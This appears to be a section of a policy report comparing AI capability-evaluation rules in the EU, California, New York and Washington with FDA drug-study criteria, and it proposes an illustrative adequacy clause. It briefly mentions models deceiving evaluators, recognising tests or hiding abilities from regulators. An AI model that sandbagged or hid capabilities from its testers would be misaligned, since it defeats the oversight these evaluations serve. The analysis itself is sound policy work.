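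Appendix 3 also covers elicitation, which the drug regulation has no separate rule for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must also match both the abilities of likely misusers and how the company expects people to use the model.

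The Code is a real improvement on the wording of Article 55. A developer that tested a model only with its safeguards on, mistook its refusals for inability and reported a low score would breach the Code, but Article 55 alone does not clearly forbid this.

### Could an official in Brussels reject a report?

Signatories send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Some requirements are precise enough for an official to check by reading the report, without an expert's help. For example, the Code requires a report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples may also show that a tool was broken or that the model refused to answer.

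For comparison, suppose the company made the mistake described earlier and treated 1,000 results from 50 tasks as independent. The official might notice, and she could say that the evaluation lacks internal validity. But the company did measure its uncertainty, and the Code has no rule that repeated attempts at one task must be given less weight than attempts at separate tasks. Both sides would need statisticians to argue the point at the hearing that the official had hoped to avoid.

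She might still win, because the company's analysis is wrong. "Internal validity" is about as vague as the drug regulation's "adequate assurance", but a vague criterion can still decide a case after argument.

An official can sometimes enforce the elicitation rule, even though it sets no minimum number of tokens and she can't easily prove how much effort a real attacker would make. Suppose the company's report describes the relevant attacker as a criminal group with $10,000 to spend, but also reveals that the company stopped each test after $10 of computing. The official can reject that evaluation just by comparing the two figures in the report. The Code requires companies to work out scenarios of how harm could come about, so she will often have something to compare the tests with, though the comparison is harder if the company describes the attacker vaguely.

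Several of the Code's general principles give companies more room to argue. Reports should be detailed in proportion to the risk. Signatories can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out a risk. This should mainly help makers of weaker models, because current tests can't conclusively rule out risks from the strongest ones. Under the Code, achieving equal or better safety more efficiently by other means should be recognised as progress. This resembles the FDA's waiver, except that the company doesn't have to name the criterion that doesn't fit and explain why.

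The Code also requires outside evaluators, with two broad exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can do without them if it has shown that its model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. If it uses them, it must give them adequate access, for example to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which would remove one common cause of falsely low scores.

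The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it cannot refuse approval over a bad evaluation as the FDA can. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model, order a recall and impose fines. An official who finds a report unconvincing can therefore ask for more information or test the model herself, which is probably better for the public than a long argument over the report. But she has to take the initiative while the company is free to sell the model, much as the FDA had to with the old drugs.

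She may also be short of time. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's presumption of risk, which is based on the amount of computing used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They also urged the Commission to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people. A staff of that size could settle most disputes with 15 careful companies by talking, as the FDA usually does with companies before a trial. With hundreds of models, the office might have far more files than it could argue about, as the FDA did in 1969.

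METR (2025) turned the Code into a template for companies writing their own safety frameworks. The template has entries for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and elicitation, and for safety margins in case a test understated the danger. It makes the Code easier to follow, but each company must still decide how large a margin is appropriate.

### California and the other states

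California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

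None of this sets a standard for the tests themselves. A company could meet the duty to summarise its assessment by truthfully describing a very easy test. The state's attorney general can act if the summary is missing or materially misleading, or if the company broke a promise in its own framework. A precise framework therefore gives the attorney general more to enforce, which gives a cautious company a reason to write a vague one. If a company promises to give its model 100 million tokens per attempt and then reports using 10 million, the breach is obvious, but it is hard to say what would breach a promise to run "appropriate evaluations".

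SB 53 lets the developer choose both the claim and the method for supporting it. A drug company also chooses its own claim, but it has to support the claim under criteria it did not write.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a criterion for the quality of tests. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. An outside expert could have judged this by trying to repeat the test from the record, or often just by noticing that prompts or settings were missing. Later amendments, which brought the act much closer to California's law, seem to have removed the clause. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

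Two California laws from 2026 concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors. The drug statute also requires qualified experts, but their qualifications don't make a study adequate. The FDA faulted one of the reports on Lutrexin even though a professor of obstetrics had written it. Without agreed criteria, an auditor has to use her own, so a company that can choose its auditor may also be able to choose the criteria. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315.

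### An "FDA for AI" in Washington

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, publicly likened a planned review of AI models to the FDA's approval of drugs. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes the leaked draft of the order, under which companies could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified evaluations. A clause forbade reading the order as authorising a licensing requirement.

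So the draft lacked the veto that people usually mean by "an FDA for AI". President Trump still called off the signing on May 21, saying the order "could have been a blocker".

Trump signed a weaker version on June 2, which keeps the ban on licensing. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that the voluntary access would now last "up to" 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts those days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before a public launch. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* instead described them as the 30 days before a model's public release.

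The order also requires federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The head of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The process does not assess the company's own evaluation of its model, so the order gives officials no grounds for rejecting a company's report. The process also measures only cyber abilities, so a model's ability to help with biological weapons does not affect the designation.

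There is a decent argument for keeping such tests secret, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and some of the questions might help an attacker. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish its criteria, such as how many different tasks it uses and how much computing time the model gets. Görgen notes that the FDA's rules are open to public comment, while secrecy is the norm for intelligence agencies.

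A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the testing framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that nobody outside could tell what standards companies had to meet. Neither the companies nor the government had to release results or disclose who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check his account.

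The federal government has a civilian AI testing centre in the Commerce Department. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

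Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that politics will bias its findings. Senator Mark Warner and the Center for Democracy and Technology had already warned that the June order might be used to put political pressure on companies. Published criteria would offer some protection, because officials would have to name the requirement that a report fails. That would make it harder to punish a company for its politics and give the company a specific claim to dispute.

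On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but, as NPR noted, there is no uniform set of rules for these evaluators. Scott Kupor, a leader of the president's new AI task force, told an interviewer in October that the government would not simply wait for companies "to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the task force is considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently. The task force will need to decide what an evaluation must contain before anyone can verify that one was adequate.

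### The most precise texts bind nobody

The most detailed American guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the federal testing centre. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. Its steps are to define the objective, choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The drug regulation follows much the same order, from a statement of objectives to an adequate analysis.

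A second NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. In the earlier example of 50 tasks, these two accuracies had different standard errors.

NIST recommends statistical models that estimate how hard each question is as well as how good each AI model is. In a simple version, if p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty, then

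log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. It falls to about 12 per cent if the question is 2 units harder and rises to about 88 per cent if it is 2 units easier. A statistician can fit this formula to many results to estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty, and so how much the score would probably change with a fresh set. The estimate depends on the benchmark being a fair sample of the questions that matter, so it can't account for a type of attack that the benchmark leaves out.

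A tester who followed both documents would avoid the mistake with the 1,000 results, and the official could cite the documents against a company that made it. But they are guidance, so the company could answer that it was free to use another method. They might gain some legal force indirectly through SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. A company that promised to follow NIST's guidance could then be held to it.

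RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both benchmarks and uplift trials for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It suggests practices collected from fields such as statistics, psychology and biology, and arranges them by stage, from design to documentation. Of these texts, it is the closest in subject matter to the drug regulation, because uplift trials have human participants.

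STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most useful document for judging an evaluation from its report alone. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and limited the first version to tests for chemical and biological threats. Under STREAM, a report should describe the model and the test, and explain why the test is relevant to a particular threat, how the testers graded answers, how well people did on the same questions, and how the results affected the company's conclusion. A reader can check nearly all of this from the report. A report that gives neither a human baseline nor a reason for omitting one falls short of the standard, and expert testimony can't make up for the omission.

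However, a report can satisfy STREAM and still describe a bad evaluation, for example if the developer gives the model a tiny token budget and discloses it. Many items in the drug regulation also require only a description, but the regulation adds a few requirements for the study itself, most importantly a valid comparison with a control.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the four most informative texts with the drug criteria and adds a row for elicitation. It omits Article 55 and the June order because neither mentions any of the criteria directly.

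| Criterion | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | NIST's 2026 documents | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives and method of analysis | Tests must suit the risk; no analysis plan fixed in advance | Company describes its own thresholds | Recommended | Report what results would show |
| Valid comparison with a control | Control of confounding variables, as an example | No | Comparison between models | Report human baselines |
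| Suitable subjects or tasks | External validity | No | Choose a benchmark that fits the objective | Report relevance to the threat |
| Assignment that minimises bias | Not named | No | Not relevant to automated tests | Not named for benchmarks |
| Measures against bias | Minimise deception by the model | No | In general terms | Report how answers were graded |
| Well-defined and reliable assessment | Reproducibility | No | In general terms | Report scoring method |
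| Adequate analysis | Significance and power, as examples | No | Recommended in detail | Report runs and uncertainty |
| Standardised test article | Implied by reproducibility | No | Record model and settings | Report exact version |
| Elicitation | State of the art; match likely misusers | No | In general terms | Report methods used |
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Binding | None | None |

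The binding law in the table specifies almost nothing about method, and the two texts that specify the most are not binding. The Code is in between. It names most of the criteria and is backed by the AI Act, but its most important terms describe qualities an evaluation should have, while the drug regulation more often describes what a study must do or contain.

None of the four texts requires a developer to write down how it will analyze the results before it sees them, or to run its test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. They also don't set a minimum number of different tasks or require an upper bound on how often the model might succeed. The Code does have something like an expiry date, since signatories must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. But a developer could submit every update on time without showing that its tests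 would have detected the dangerous ability if the model had it.

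## What would a legal definition of an adequate capability evaluation say?

Since 2024, academics, advocacy groups and members of Congress have published plans for regulating the testing of AI models. Most describe in detail who should judge a test and what should happen afterwards, but include much less about what makes a test adequate.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would work for AI at present. A regulator needs a definite thing to approve, but other people can change a model's abilities after release by training it further or building new software around it. The regulator also has to know who is developing models, which is difficult if small or foreign laboratories can do so unnoticed. Drug reviewers know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use decades of data to estimate how likely a drug is to cause them. Nobody can put a comparable probability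 on an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell think this lack of "large samples and well-defined risks" is perhaps the most important obstacle.

That is a strong objection to a rule requiring developers to show how likely a disaster is, since nobody has seen 300 AI disasters. It is much weaker against a rule about capability evaluations, because a tester can give a model 300 tasks.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes a Federal AI Administration modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Aviation rules can be concrete. For example, once a two-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. *Certified Safe* calls for a similar list of demonstrable, specific and comprehensive requirements for each AI model. It does not supply the list, and says a sufficient one would probably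 be longer than the whole report.

*Certified Safe* gives a low rate of harmful answers on a bias test such as BBQ as an example of a specific requirement. Desai and colleagues later found that one widely used BBQ score ranks models much as reasoning tests do, so a requirement based on that score might reward a company for making its model better at reasoning rather than less biased. Regulators care about an aircraft's rate of climb itself, whereas a benchmark score is only a proxy for what they care about. *Certified Safe* does warn that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety.

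The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, consulted experts on drugs and AI for *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* The institute concludes that the FDA's approach suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance all the harms that a general-purpose model might cause. It adds, correctly, that the makers of these models seldom make specific claims that anyone could test. A law could require them to make such claims.

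The most complete recent plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Under this plan, each developer would explain how it tests for each kind of risk and why its methods are sufficient. Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its own safety framework ("compliance") and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards ("adequacy"). ARI would eventually let accredited private firms judge compliance, but never adequacy. The plan leaves the standards to the regulator, much as Congress did in 1962.

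The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill with a testing requirement, also uses the word "adequate", according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert (2026). The bill defines acceptable risk mitigation as mitigation "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest officials could easily disagree about whether a model's risk mitigation meets that definition.

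Researchers have come closer to defining the evidence itself. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, describes a suitable evaluation as one that gives real information about a risk and can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance. The second condition is close to assay sensitivity in drug trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that a laboratory can calculate before running a test what claims it can support, given the rate of harmful answers, the sample size and the standard of proof.

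### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration modeled on the drug regulation, and nobody has proposed it in this form. It applies when a developer claims that a model's dangerous ability is below some limit. A developer who reports that a model *can* do something dangerous doesn't need it, because a single success can prove that.

An evaluation is adequate if its report shows that the developer:

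1. stated what the model cannot do, up to what limit, and for what kind of attacker
2. named the exact version of the model, the harness, the tools and the settings, and switched off any safeguards
3. compared the result with a control group or a numerical limit, and gave reasons for the choice
4. defined the range of tasks that the claim covers, and drew the test tasks from it by a stated method
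5. spent at least as much money and time on elicitation as the attacker in the claim could, and reported whether the score was still rising at the end
6. kept graders from knowing which model or group produced each result, and looked for signs that the model recognised the test
7. filed a dated plan before anyone could compare the results, with rules for scoring, crashes, refusals, cheating and stopping, and disclosed every departure from it
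8. ran the same test on a model or a group of people with the capability, and detected it
9. calculated a 95 per cent upper bound that lies below the limit, treating each task as one observation however often the model attempted it
10. set an expiry date no more than six months after testing ended, or earlier if the model changes

The regulator may waive any element except the first two, if the developer explains why the element does not fit and what it did instead.

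The first element requires the developer to make a testable claim. For trials with people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests checking whether the researchers can state their finding in one sentence that names the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its uncertainty, the comparison and the study period. If they can't, they have probably claimed too much.

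The fourth element is the hardest to write precisely. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a test of whether a model can discover new weaknesses in software. If the tester gives the model code that contains a known weakness, the test may measure only whether the model can exploit it. Even if a report on this test were complete and honest, a reader would need to know something about hacking to see the problem.

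The seventh element would be new for most of the field. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences do not require researchers to register their plans in advance, and recommends that they introduce this requirement. The element allows departures from the plan because a rigid rule would sometimes make testers report an analysis they have since recognised as poor. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends accepting changes that researchers disclose and justify.

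### Two evaluations under the clause

Companies might cite two of the evaluations described earlier as evidence of safety. One developer might cite the Cambridge laboratory trial to claim that its models less than double a novice's chance of making a virus. Another, whose model failed all five of its attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack before April 2026, might claim that an attacker with the same token budget would succeed in fewer than 10 per cent of such attacks. Neither Hong and colleagues nor the institute made these claims, so finding the evaluations inadequate to support them would not be a criticism of the researchers' work.

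In the table, "face" means an official can judge the element by reading the report, and "expert" means she needs expert judgment.

| Element | How to judge it | Novice biology trial | UK network range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Face | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Model and harness | Face | Fails: participants switched between three companies' models, and the researchers added two during the trial | Passes if the developer describes the harness as well as the model and token budget |
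| 3. Comparison or limit | Face for the number, expert for the reasons | Passes on the control group; experts may dispute whether doubling is the right limit | Cannot be judged until the developer gives a reason for 10 per cent |
| 4. Tasks | Expert | Cannot be judged on paper: virologists would have to say how well a harmless virus stands in for a dangerous one | Fails: one network without active defenders is not a sample of networks |
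| 5. Elicitation | Face for the amounts, expert for the quality | Probably passes for novices, who took a course and used models without filters | Cannot be judged: a larger budget might have changed the result |
| 6. Bias | Expert | Passes for assessors and analysts | Cannot be judged: nobody can be sure that the model was trying |
| 7. Plan | Face | Passes, with disclosed changes | Cannot be judged unless somebody fixed the number of attempts in advance |
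| 8. Positive control | Face for its presence, expert for its quality | Fails: no group had help of a kind that works | Fails before April 2026; passes for later models |
| 9. Uncertainty | Face | Fails: the upper bound is a 2.62-fold increase | Fails: the upper bound is 95 per cent |
| 10. Expiry | Face | Passes, for four days | Lapsed by October 2026 |
| Waiver | Expert | Could cover the missing positive control | Could cover the use of a single network |

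The 95 per cent in the ninth row comes from treating the network as one task. A single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 per cent, so it provides almost no evidence about other networks. If the developer limited its claim to this network, the five attempts would count separately and the bound would fall to 45 per cent, still far above 10 per cent.

The trial failed the eighth element because all 153 participants had either AI models or only the internet. Researchers could add a third group that works with an experienced laboratory tutor. If that group did no better than the internet group, the tasks would probably be too hard, or the eight weeks too short, to reveal any kind of help. Adding this group would make an expensive trial about 50% larger, but it would show whether the trial could detect useful help.

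The trial's result would have expired almost at once, because the paper came out only four days before the six months were up.

An official could reject both claims using only the relevant report and some arithmetic, because the trial fails elements 2, 8 and 9 and the network test fails 8 and 9. That would mean rejecting a claim based on one of the most careful AI evaluations published, which suggests that very few current evaluations would pass. The FDA was in the same position in 1970, when hardly any old drug studies met its criteria. Whether such a strict standard is reasonable depends on what happens to a company that fails it.

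### What would failing do?

A developer that fails the test has not supported its claim, but its model may still be safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related dispute over who must produce the evidence. A regulator who has to prove danger would need more than a high score, because a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Some want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" instead, as companies do in other high-risk industries. The clause also requires developers to produce the evidence, but it leaves open what happens if they don't.

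The most severe consequence would be a ban on releasing the model. The drug rule worked because drugs had to meet it to be approved, and the AI Now Institute calls control over market entry the FDA's "big stick".

But a ban would stop many fairly safe models, because a model well below the limit can still fail the test by chance. A ban also wouldn't remove the danger from the dangerous models. An unapproved drug sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, while someone can steal an unreleased model or build a similar one. The developer can also use the model internally, which is why ARI would apply its rules to internal use.

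ARI also proposes that a developer pause further development or deployment while it and the regulator dispute whether a safety measure is adequate. The developer would then want a quick decision, whereas the makers of old drugs gained from delay in the 1960s. But an official who wanted to stop a model could keep the dispute open, so such a rule would need a deadline.

A milder law would let the company release the model but forbid it to claim publicly that its tests had found no dangerous capability. This is close to how drug labels work. It also fits American advertising law, under which the Federal Trade Commission already expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. The clause would define a reasonable basis for this kind of claim.

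The obvious way for a company to avoid such a law is to release its model without any safety claim, which would leave the public knowing less than before. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every developer of a leading model either to make a supported claim or to state that it has none. Similarly, makers of dietary supplements in the United States who say that a product supports healthy bones must add that the FDA has not evaluated the statement. Customers can ignore a notice like that, but a government department or a hospital choosing an AI supplier probably wouldn't. Rules about what companies may or must say can also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which the AI Now Institute gives as a reason why regulating sales may be preferable to regulating marketing.

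The third possibility is an adverse audit opinion. An independent auditor would apply the clause and publish a finding that the evaluation did not meet it, leaving insurers, investors and customers to decide how to respond. This would need no licensing agency, but it would work only if they acted on the finding. Doctors and insurers can refuse to prescribe or cover a drug that the FDA has approved, and the AI Now Institute considers them an important second line of defence. Few people are in a comparable position with AI.

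Auditors would also need protection from the companies that pay them. ARI suggests passing all fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer, and rotating auditors. The clause itself would also help by letting private auditors check the elements that anyone can judge from the report and leaving the government to decide whether the tasks and the limit make sense.

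A law against unsupported claims seems the best place to start. If the government wrongly rejected a claim, the company would lose only a sentence from its publicity, so the government could set a strict standard while testers learn how to meet it. A release ban would need a looser limit, or a rule that allowed a few successes in a larger number of tasks. American drug law also began with weaker powers. Carpenter and Ezell note that under the 1906 law the government could only inspect drugs and remove them after they were on sale, and that the requirement to prove effectiveness came 56 years later.

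### Is it too early to write anything down?

The FDA's criteria rested on principles that nobody in court disputed, but AI testers agree on less. *Certified Safe* calls the difficulty of writing a reliable list of requirements perhaps the greatest threat to its plan, and the European workshops found no clear scientific method for deciding when it is proportionate for a regulator to demand an evaluation.

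But some elements are more disputed than others. Statisticians settled long ago that researchers should write down their analysis in advance and that repeated measurements of one thing are not independent. Few testers would object to reporting the version of the model. Reasonable people disagree about how much elicitation is enough and which tasks represent a real threat, and on those questions the clause requires the developer only to state and defend its choice. A legislature could enact the settled elements first.

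The clause also cannot specify every danger to test for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A developer could satisfy the clause for biological weapons and computer attacks while its model had a dangerous ability that nobody had thought of. Drug trials have a similar weakness, but drug reviewers have a much longer list of past harms to work from.

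### Rules that age and tests that leak

AI models change much faster than federal regulations. Any rule that named a particular benchmark would soon be useless, since models reach the top score on most benchmarks within a few years. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues for ongoing, legally grounded evaluation instead of occasional tests.

The drug regulation has lasted since 1970 because it describes what a good study looks like without naming any drug or disease. The clause does the same. The regulator could put details that go out of date quickly, such as token budgets, into guidance and revise them every year. It could also borrow a practice from the FAA, which adds special conditions to its standard rules when it meets an unusual design. The FAA added 32 for the Airbus A380.

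The FDA is considering how to keep up with changing AI in medical devices. Digital Health Insights reports on one idea, in which a device that uses generative AI would first pass a set of tests, perhaps run by independent adjudicators, and then undergo some testing in real conditions. The company might also have to retest the device periodically, because performance can drift as the patients, the data or the underlying model change.

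Regulators struggle to enforce duties that fall due after a product goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An expiry date works better because the claim lapses automatically if the developer does nothing.

Trials with people are too slow for a developer to repeat for every model. The developer could use them to find out which quick computer tests predict what people achieve in a laboratory, and then rely on those tests for later models. It would need to check that the tests still predict this whenever models start to help people in a new way, for example by watching them through a camera as they work.

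Companies will also learn to pass any fixed test. The clause specifies the method but not the questions, so a tester can write new questions each time. *Certified Safe* adds that the regulator should build up private tests and repeat a sample of the company's experiments without announcing which ones.

Even a modest number of repeats can catch a cheat. Suppose a developer reports 300 failed tasks, but the model can reliably do 10 of them. The regulator repeats 60 tasks at random. The chance that it misses all ten is

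(240/300) × (239/299) × … × (231/291) ≈ 0.10,

so it has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the developer hands over the same model it tested and that the model doesn't hide its ability from the regulator too.

A developer could also game the first element by making a claim so narrow that it means little, such as that a novice with $10 could not make one particular virus. The clause would not prevent this, but readers would see the $10 limit, and a regulator could issue guidance setting the minimum skill and budget of the attacker a claim must cover.

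### Cost, secrecy and staff

Good evaluations are expensive and slow. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments that precede the FDA's decision. Peltzman's complaint that some useful drugs never reach patients would also apply to useful AI models. The AI Now Institute (2024), which broadly favours FDA-style rules, admits that the regulatory hurdles for drugs hinder competition between companies.

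Testing a model without human participants costs the largest developers little compared with training it. ARI would cover only companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If each of 300 tasks cost $1,000 to run, the total would be $300,000, or 0.3 per cent of $100 million. Writing the tasks and paying experts to elicit the model's abilities would add to this, and a trial with people would add much more.

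The objection gets stronger as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* projected that the cost of training a model with the same abilities would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million by 2028. The same $300,000 would then be 30 per cent of the training cost. ARI's spending threshold would spare small developers that expense, but it would do so even if their models were dangerous. ARI would have the regulator regularly review the computing threshold and eventually define covered models by what they can do.

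Secrecy is a harder problem for tests of biological weapons capability, but a developer can publish most of what the clause requires without revealing the tasks, including the number of tasks, the token budget, the date of the plan and the upper bound. For the rest, an independent body could vouch for a confidential report, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded companies' published reports against the STREAM reporting standard, and its reviewers already counted details withheld for security reasons as reported if a third party had attested to them.

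The government also needs people who can judge the difficult elements. According to *Certified Safe*, about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government, while the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts. American agencies had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The American AI testing centre is tiny by comparison. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, warns that the plan's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not spell out.

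A shortage of experts is a good argument for writing the clause. Officials without a doctorate in AI could check half of its ten elements from the report alone and send back the evaluations that fail them. The experts could then spend their time on tasks, elicitation and bias. The FDA wrote its criteria in 1969 for much the same reason. *Certified Safe* adds that only a few leading models would need review at any one time, and that the agency could hire academics for particular cases. Still, a regulator with no experts would soon accept bad evaluations because they were well documented.

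### The case against unwritten criteria

In a July critique, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes both FDA-style approval for AI and what the White House has been doing instead. It argues that an agency with the power to approve models would probably come under the influence of large companies, and that politicians would use the agency against companies they dislike.

By Cato's account, the supposedly voluntary federal review of AI models is worse. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable stayed offline for weeks. The government gave its evidence verbally and produced no expert report. Cato complains that nobody knows what made the models too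 dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. ARI, which wants far more regulation than Cato does, also complains about "unspecified criteria".

The Cato Institute concedes that the FDA follows an established process, decides on technical grounds and answers to Congress. It wants Congress to set clear parameters for AI that cover only significant risks, with checks on the officials who apply them. It does not draft those parameters, but its argument supports something like the clause, since published criteria offer some protection against political decisions.

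Cato would probably reply that written criteria can turn into a licence, and that officials can apply even clear rules unfairly. The FDA's early refusals to hold hearings on old drugs give that worry some support. But because the FDA had published its criteria, the Supreme Court could review how the agency had applied them to Hynson's studies. A court has very little to review when the government acts on verbal evidence and unpublished standards.

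The clause sets out what a developer must show before it can claim that a capability is below a limit, so it would not settle the Fable case. A government that wants to shut down a model already in use should have to produce its own evidence. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. Congress defined "substantial evidence" for drugs in 1962, but ARI has not yet said what it would mean for a government trying to stop an AI model.
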